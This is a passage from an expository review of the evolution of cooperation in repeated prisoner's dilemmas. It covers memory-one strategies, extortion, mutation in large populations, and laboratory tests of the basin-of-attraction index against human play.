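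Random responses help players who remember only their partner's last move more than players who also remember their own. They make generous tit-for-tat possible for the first group, while the second can already use WSLS. When cooperating reduced a player's payoff only slightly, Baek and colleagues found more cooperation among deterministic memory-one strategies than among random ones. Randomised versions of WSLS took longer to recover from errors, and some drifted into forms that ALLD could invade.

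One successful strategy from a randomly drawn set cooperated only after its partner had exploited it. A pure ALLD player could invade a population of these players, but mutants drawn at random from a continuous range almost never have cooperation probabilities of exactly zero. Against nearly all the mutants that did appear, the strategy behaved like ALLD, while among its own kind it occasionally cooperated and earned more. Testing a strategy against every possible invader may therefore not show how long it will survive against the invaders that actually arise.

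A strategy can also help another without becoming common itself. In the 2007 model of Imhof and colleagues, when WSLS and ALLD compete alone under weak selection, WSLS is more common in the long run only if b/c > 3. At b/c = 3, WSLS's invasion threshold is one half and the two strategies are equally common. This criterion compares transitions in both directions, unlike the one-third law, which compares a mutant with a neutral one. If TFT and ALLC are also available, WSLS needs only b/c > 2, because TFT can invade a population of defectors and WSLS can then replace TFT.

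At the running payoffs, WSLS can't complete this process, because ALLD can invade it. Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, might help in such cases. Imhof and colleagues calculated that in a population of 10,000 with four strategies and b/c = 1.5, ALLD predominated 97% of the time. When they added a generous tit-for-tat that forgave a tenth of defections, ALLD predominated 36% of the time and the new strategy 63%. A version that forgave half of all defections predominated less than 1% of the time.

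### Extortion as a way out of defection

William Press and Freeman Dyson found memory-one strategies that guarantee their user a chosen multiple of the partner's gain over mutual defection. An extortioner with a factor of 3 gains three times as much above P as its partner does, whatever the partner plays. With the running payoffs in an endless game, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the partner, and 0 after mutual defection. Its long-run payoffs are:

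| Partner | Extortioner earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| ALLD | 1 | 1 |
| TFT | 1 | 1 |
| Another extortioner | 1 | 1 |

An extortioner's partner does best by cooperating, even though the extortioner gets most of the benefit. But two extortioners can't both gain three times as much as the other, so neither gains anything. A strategy that does well in a single match can therefore do badly once it is common.

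Extortioners can drift into a population of ALLD because both strategies earn 1 there. A lone ALLC player would earn nothing among defectors, but among extortioners it earns 1.91 while they earn 1, so cooperation can spread. Under the replicator equation, extortioners and ALLC players settle at shares of 4/9 and 5/9 if no other strategy appears. Everyone then earns 2.52, but a defector would earn 3.22, so this mix can't last once ALLD returns.

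*Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* examines players who interact only with their neighbours. With imitation or birth–death updating, the outcomes matched earlier results for freely mixing populations. When players instead chose the best reply to their current neighbours, extortion became stable through neutral drift. Extortioners helped cooperators establish themselves among defectors, and extortioners and cooperators could form a checkerboard pattern. Defectors sometimes broke up the pattern, but drift then reintroduced extortioners and the process started again. Extortion's lasting success in this model depended on the updating rule and the neighbourhood structure.

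### Larger populations with more mutation

The rare-mutation chain cannot represent several mutant strategies competing at once, which is a serious limitation if diversity itself helps cooperation. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* identifies two ways it might: a steady supply of different strategies undermines populations of defectors, and a varied community of cooperators resists invasion better than a uniform one. The paper's simulations used at most 200 individuals because every individual played against every other.

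In August 2026, Nowak extended the work to populations of up to 100,000. In the standard version, each individual picks one random partner per generation, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to the population size. Individuals then revise their strategies by pairwise comparison, based on all the games they played. Mutants can have any memory-one strategy, but each cooperation probability has a one-third chance of being almost 0 and a one-third chance of being almost 1.

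With 100 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.0001, payoffs stayed low in many of the prisoner's dilemmas Nowak simulated. With 1,000 individuals and a rate of 0.01, memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in all of them. In some of these games, players get the maximum by taking turns exploiting each other, and the populations evolved to do this too. Some populations of 1,000 and 10,000 cooperated at high rates even when helping had a cost of 0.997 and a benefit of 1.

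To find out why size and mutation mattered, Nowak measured how long populations stayed in cooperative and defecting states. A population entered the cooperative state when its average payoff rose above 90% of the possible range, and left it when that payoff fell below 70%. The gap between the thresholds kept small fluctuations from counting as a collapse.

Higher mutation rates shortened periods of defection at every population size, because strategies like TFT appeared more often and could form a group large enough to spread. They also shortened periods of cooperation in populations of 100, but in populations of 500 and 1,000 those periods stayed about as long or became longer, until mutation was frequent enough to overwhelm selection.

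Nowak argues that cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards forgiving too much. In a large population, mutation can maintain a variety of reciprocal strategies, which slows the drift to ALLC. At N = 1,000 and β = 100, populations cooperated nearly all the time when the mutation rate was between 0.005 and 0.05. At rates below 0.0001, they spent more time defecting than cooperating.

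The two models introduce mutants differently, which can explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which larger populations favoured ALLD. In the rare-mutation chain, the descendants of a single TFT player must grow to hundreds without help from further mutations. In Nowak's simulation, a population of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 0.01 produces about ten mutants per generation, drawn from a much wider set of strategies. Together, these mutants can cross a threshold that would stop any of them alone.

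The choice of mutants still affects the outcome. When Nowak drew cooperation probabilities uniformly between their limits, few games reached the maximum payoff. When every probability had to be almost 0 or almost 1, memory-one strategies failed to reach it in many games, while strategies that remembered two rounds reached it in all of them. Baek and colleagues had already found that favouring near-certain responses could greatly increase cooperation when errors were rare.

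Nowak's results and the evidence that diversity slows the drift to ALLC both come from simulation. The longer periods of cooperation fit that explanation, but no one has yet proved how large or diverse a population must be to slow the drift. Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem doesn't apply to these populations, because new mutants arrive long before earlier ones have died out or taken over.

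## Predictions compared with human play

Laboratory experiments can test the prediction that TFT will displace ALLD only if its initial share of the population exceeds the invasion threshold x*. In a typical experiment, students spend about an hour playing a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, each with a new partner. After each round, a computer decides at random whether the game continues, with a probability everyone knows. Strategies spread only because people change how they play as they gain experience.

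### From a share to a belief

A new subject has to guess how many of the others reciprocate. If the partner plays TFT with probability p and ALLD otherwise, TFT has the higher expected payoff when p is above x*, the same threshold as for population shares. In the running example, a subject who thinks that more than one partner in 17 reciprocates expects to earn more from TFT than from ALLD.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used x* as an index of how hard it is to establish cooperation. Experimenters call it the size of the basin of attraction of Always Defect, because defecting has the higher expected payoff whenever a player believes the probability that the partner will use the cooperative strategy is below x*. They usually compute it with Grim instead of TFT, which gives the same number because both strategies earn the same payoffs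 against ALLD and against copies of themselves. If no belief makes cooperation worthwhile, the index is 1.

A simpler prediction is that people will cooperate whenever cooperation can be an equilibrium, which here requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Unlike the index, this condition doesn't depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, so the two predictions differ when S is low.

### Six games in New York

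Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 games each, in 18 sessions of 12 to 20 people. T was always 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12, while R and δ varied between sessions. The last two columns show the percentage of students who cooperated in the first round of a game.

| δ | R | Index | Very first game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 1 | 34% | 10% |
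| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

Beginners responded only weakly to the payoffs and hardly at all to δ. The large differences emerged as players gained experience. In the first row, where only defection is an equilibrium, cooperation fell from 29% in games that began within a session's first ten rounds to 6% in games that began after round 110.

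In the other five rows cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it didn't reliably grow. Averaged over those rows, it rose only from 39% to 50%, and in eight of the 15 sessions it was lower in the last game than in the first. The index is a better predictor of whether cooperation grows. Cooperation fell from 31% to 22% where the index was above one half and rose from 47% to 71% in the nine sessions where it was below. Even so, cooperation ended lower than it began in three of those nine sessions.

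Economists call cooperation risk dominant when the index is below one half, because a player who thinks the other is equally likely to be a reciprocator or a defector then does better by cooperating. The replicator equation instead suggests comparing the index with the share of people who start out cooperating. If everyone who cooperated in the first round of the first game counts as a TFT player, the equation correctly predicts the direction of change in five of the six rows. The exception is δ = 1/2 with R = 48, where 57% started out cooperating, well above the 38% threshold, but cooperation averaged only 39% over all games. Some of those early cooperators may not have been reciprocators, and chance matters a good deal in groups of fewer than 20.

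Chance events in a student's earlier games also affected how they played. Students were more likely to open by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, by between 7 and 34 percentage points depending on the treatment. In most treatments they were also more likely to cooperate after a long game than after a short one, even though the length of one game gives no information about the length of the next.

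### Pooling the experiments

A later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), reanalysed the raw data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Two thirds of the choices come from papers by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but the main results also hold in the remaining data.

To compare games with different payoffs, they rescale so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Two numbers then describe the game: g = (T − R)/(R − P), the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P), the loss from cooperating with a defector. Whenever cooperation can be an equilibrium, the index is

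(1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

The running payoffs give g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, so at δ = 0.9 the index is 0.05/0.85 = 0.059, as before.

The pooled data show that early experiments found little effect of repetition because their subjects had little experience of the game. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, who introduced the random ending, had subjects play a single game at each value of δ. Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. For the same payoffs, the survey's estimates of cooperation rise from 49% to 62% in people's first game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth.

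People cooperate less when the loss ℓ is high, as the index predicts. Two games in the survey have δ = 0.875 and easily satisfy the equilibrium condition. In one, g and ℓ are both 1/3, the index is 0.05, and 86% of subjects cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. In the other, g is 1/2, ℓ is 3.5, the index is 0.35, and about a third cooperated.

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, fitted a curve to the choices of 996 of these subjects in their 16th to 20th games. It gives the following cooperation rates:

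| Index | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 37% |
| 0.69 | 24% | 16% |

The running example has an index of 0.059, close to the top row. When the index is above one half, cooperation is low and changes little as the index rises further. Below one half, cooperation rises steadily as the index falls. The replicator equation instead predicts that each population will move to either full cooperation or full defection. Averaging over sessions with different outcomes may explain some of the gradual slope, but individuals are also less consistent than the equation assumes.

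The survey can't show that x* is the best possible index. In the seventh game, x* has a correlation of −0.92 across the data with a rival measure, the distance between δ and the value of δ at which x* equals one half, so the existing experiments can't distinguish the two. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022) say it is still unclear exactly what determines cooperation, and point out that a significant proportion of people always defect even where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

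### When the last round is known

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, adapted the index to games of exactly H rounds. Against a Grim player, Grim earns H and ALLD earns 1 + g in rescaled payoffs. Against ALLD, they earn −ℓ and 0. Setting the expected payoffs equal gives

index = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g).

Here the index is only a rule of thumb, since a player who cooperated until the last round and then defected would do better than Grim. But it separates two explanations for why people cooperate more in longer games. One is that people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. The other is that more rounds make successful cooperation more valuable, while a reciprocator still risks only one round of exploitation.

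Embrey and colleagues set R = 51 and P = 39 and chose the other payoffs so that a hard game of eight rounds and an easy game of four had the same index. The table gives first-round cooperation:

| T, S | Rounds | Index | Games 1–15 | Games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87, 5 | 4 | 1 | 29% | 20% |
| 87, 5 | 8 | 0.41 | 49% | 57% |
| 63, 22 | 4 | 0.41 | 49% | 45% |
| 63, 22 | 8 | 0.19 | 80% | 88% |

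The two middle rows are not significantly different, which favours the second explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each row is based on three sessions and the 12-point gap in the later games is in the direction expected under the first explanation. In data from five earlier experiments, the index alone explained as much of the variation in first-round choices as g, ℓ and H entered separately.

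Theory predicts that cooperation in finitely repeated games will eventually disappear, as Nachbar found in simulations and Cressman proved. In the laboratory, cooperation declined from the last rounds backward, but extremely slowly. People gradually settled on strategies that cooperate up to a chosen round unless the partner defects first, the family that Lindgren and Verendel started with. In the easy eight-round game, such strategies could account for 57% of play in the first game and 89% in the last. The most common round for cooperation to break down in that treatment moved earlier by about one round every ten games, as backward induction would suggest.

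Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning rule for each subject and simulated 1,000 games to project how play would develop. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80% at the end, though it was falling. In the other three treatments it soon dropped below 10%. When the simulated subjects from the easy game played the hard one, their cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games, which shows that the payoffs caused the difference.

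People may keep cooperating even longer. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) describes an online experiment in which people played ten-round games with changing partners over 20 days. At the end of the 20 days, cooperation still stayed high until round eight.

### Larger groups and conversation

A good test of the index is to change group size and the cost of cooperating in ways that should offset each other. Boczoń and colleagues did this with groups of two, four and ten, at δ = 3/4. Cooperating cost a player either $9 or $1 a round, and a round succeeded only if everyone in the group cooperated. Once a group was cooperating, each member earned $9 a round more than under mutual defection, for three further rounds on average, or $27 in total. Trying to cooperate is therefore worthwhile if the chance that all the others will cooperate is above 9/27, or one third, when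 cooperating costs $9, and above 1/27 when it costs $1.

In a pair, that chance is simply the belief about one partner. In a group of four, it is p³ if the others decide independently, so at a cost of $1 the index is the cube root of 1/27, which is again one third. The experiment included another matched pair of treatments, with an index of 0.69. These are the cooperation rates in the last five of 20 games:

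| Players | Cost | Index | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 36% | 18% |

In later rounds, the two treatments with an index of 0.33 have similar cooperation rates, both well above those of the other two treatments. The index predicts cooperation much less well in the first round, because far more people try to cooperate when it costs $1 to try. The index is a ratio of losses to gains, so it does not reflect the size of the loss. In models of finite populations, too, the size of a payoff difference determines how often people choose the action with the lower payoff.

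Another treatment changed the group size halfway through a session. Groups of four with a cost of $9 hardly cooperate. If people had kept their strategies when they moved into pairs, reciprocators would have started far below one third and, under the replicator equation, stayed there. Instead, cooperation moved towards the level of people who had played in pairs all along. People evidently reconsider their strategies when the game changes, so established defection may be easier to escape in a laboratory than the equation predicts.

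The index doesn't predict cooperation well when players can talk before the game. In groups of four with a cost of $9 that could exchange messages beforehand, 95% cooperated in the first round and 80% in later rounds. The equilibrium condition still mattered, since messages had no effect once Boczoń and colleagues lowered δ so far that cooperation was barely an equilibrium. Pricing algorithms like those companies use also behaved much like the students in these games, which suggests that the threshold matters even for learners that don't consider a partner's intentions.

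Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, tested groups of two, three, four, six and nine players. Group size did not affect the payoffs for unanimous cooperation or defection, or for a lone cooperator or defector, so the equilibrium condition stayed the same. Players could switch moves at any moment, and games lasted a minute on average. Cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine, a decline that the index predicts but the equilibrium condition does not.

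The levels of cooperation fit less well. If a round is a tenth of a second, the interval at which the software recorded play, the index in the baseline game is 0.002 for pairs and 0.45 for groups of nine. If a round is a full second, which may be closer to how fast people react, the index is 0.017 for pairs and 0.60 for groups of nine. In both cases, the curve for ordinary two-player games predicts cooperation above 85% in pairs. Cooperation probably fell short of this partly because group sizes and payoffs changed from game to game, which left players less time to learn each one. In pairs, cooperation was 29 percentage points higher in the last seven games than in the first seven.

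### Working out people's strategies

An experimenter sees only how people respond to the histories that occur. If two people cooperate in every round, either could be playing ALLC, TFT or Grim.

Experimenters can ask subjects for their strategies directly. Subjects pick a strategy from a menu, or state how they would respond to each possible outcome of the previous round, and the computer plays it for them. Rossetti and Hilbe note that this gives clear answers but hides how inconsistent people are, and a menu may lack the strategy someone wants.

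The more common method infers strategies from choices. The researcher lists some candidate strategies and assumes that each person uses one of them in every game, with occasional mistakes. The researcher then estimates the share of people using each strategy, and the error rate, by finding the values that make the observed choices most likely. Combining several games helps, because a person who looks like an ALLC player in nine of them may retaliate in the tenth. When Dal Bó and Fréchette collected both choices and stated strategies from the same people, the two methods broadly agreed.

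In their survey, ALLD, TFT and Grim together account for most behaviour in 15 of 17 treatments. WSLS is never common, though it does well in many simulations. Payoffs alone can't explain this. In three of the six New York treatments, WSLS could have deterred defectors, yet its estimated share was never above 2%. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that people find WSLS hard to read, because after a mistake it returns to cooperation only through mutual defection. When experimenters add random errors to people's moves, people become more forgiving, but they do so by overlooking a first defection.

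Yves Breitmoser disputed this in 2015, arguing that after the first round most experienced subjects choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the last outcome. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five simple strategies (the three above, ALLC and suspicious TFT) fit 79% of experienced play exactly, even in games of more than two rounds. This is a strong result, though short games have few rounds in which play could deviate from a strategy.

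Estimates for individual strategies are much less reliable, because omitting a strategy from the list inflates the estimated share of whichever listed strategy resembles it. For the New York treatment with δ = 3/4 and R = 40, an analysis with six strategies estimated the shares of ALLC and Grim at 30% and 27%. A later analysis with eleven strategies estimated them at 0% and 4%. This uncertainty matters for the theory because, in the running example, defectors can return to a cooperative population once ALLC makes up 44% of it, and these data can't reliably establish the share of ALLC among cooperators.

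### Short sessions and slow drift

The experiments test two predictions, the threshold and the direction of learning, that the replicator equation shares with any rule that moves people towards whichever of two strategies has the higher payoff. The rule that Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted to their data relies on beliefs rather than imitation. Players form beliefs from their own partners' opening moves, then usually choose whichever of TFT and ALLD has the higher expected payoff. The rule's success supports the threshold but doesn't favour the replicator equation over other learning rules.

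Sessions are also too short to show the slower movements that the theory predicts. The New York students played at most 77 games. Suppose people reconsidered after every game and were certain to copy another player only if that player earned 5 more per round. One unit of time in the replicator equation would then be five games, and TFT's rise from 7% to half of the population in the running example would take about 100 games. If playing TFT lowered a player's payoff by 0.09 per round, ALLC would need about 240 games to grow from 1% to the point where defectors start to gain.

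Simulating a fitted learning rule for 1,000 games avoids the time limit of an experiment, but the results still depend on which strategies the rule includes. Dal Bó and Fréchette's rule includes only TFT and ALLD. Embrey and colleagues used a longer list but left out ALLC because none of their subjects seemed to play it. Even the most cooperative subject defected at least 34 times. The simulated subjects in both studies could therefore stop cooperating, but they could not drift from reciprocity to unconditional cooperation.
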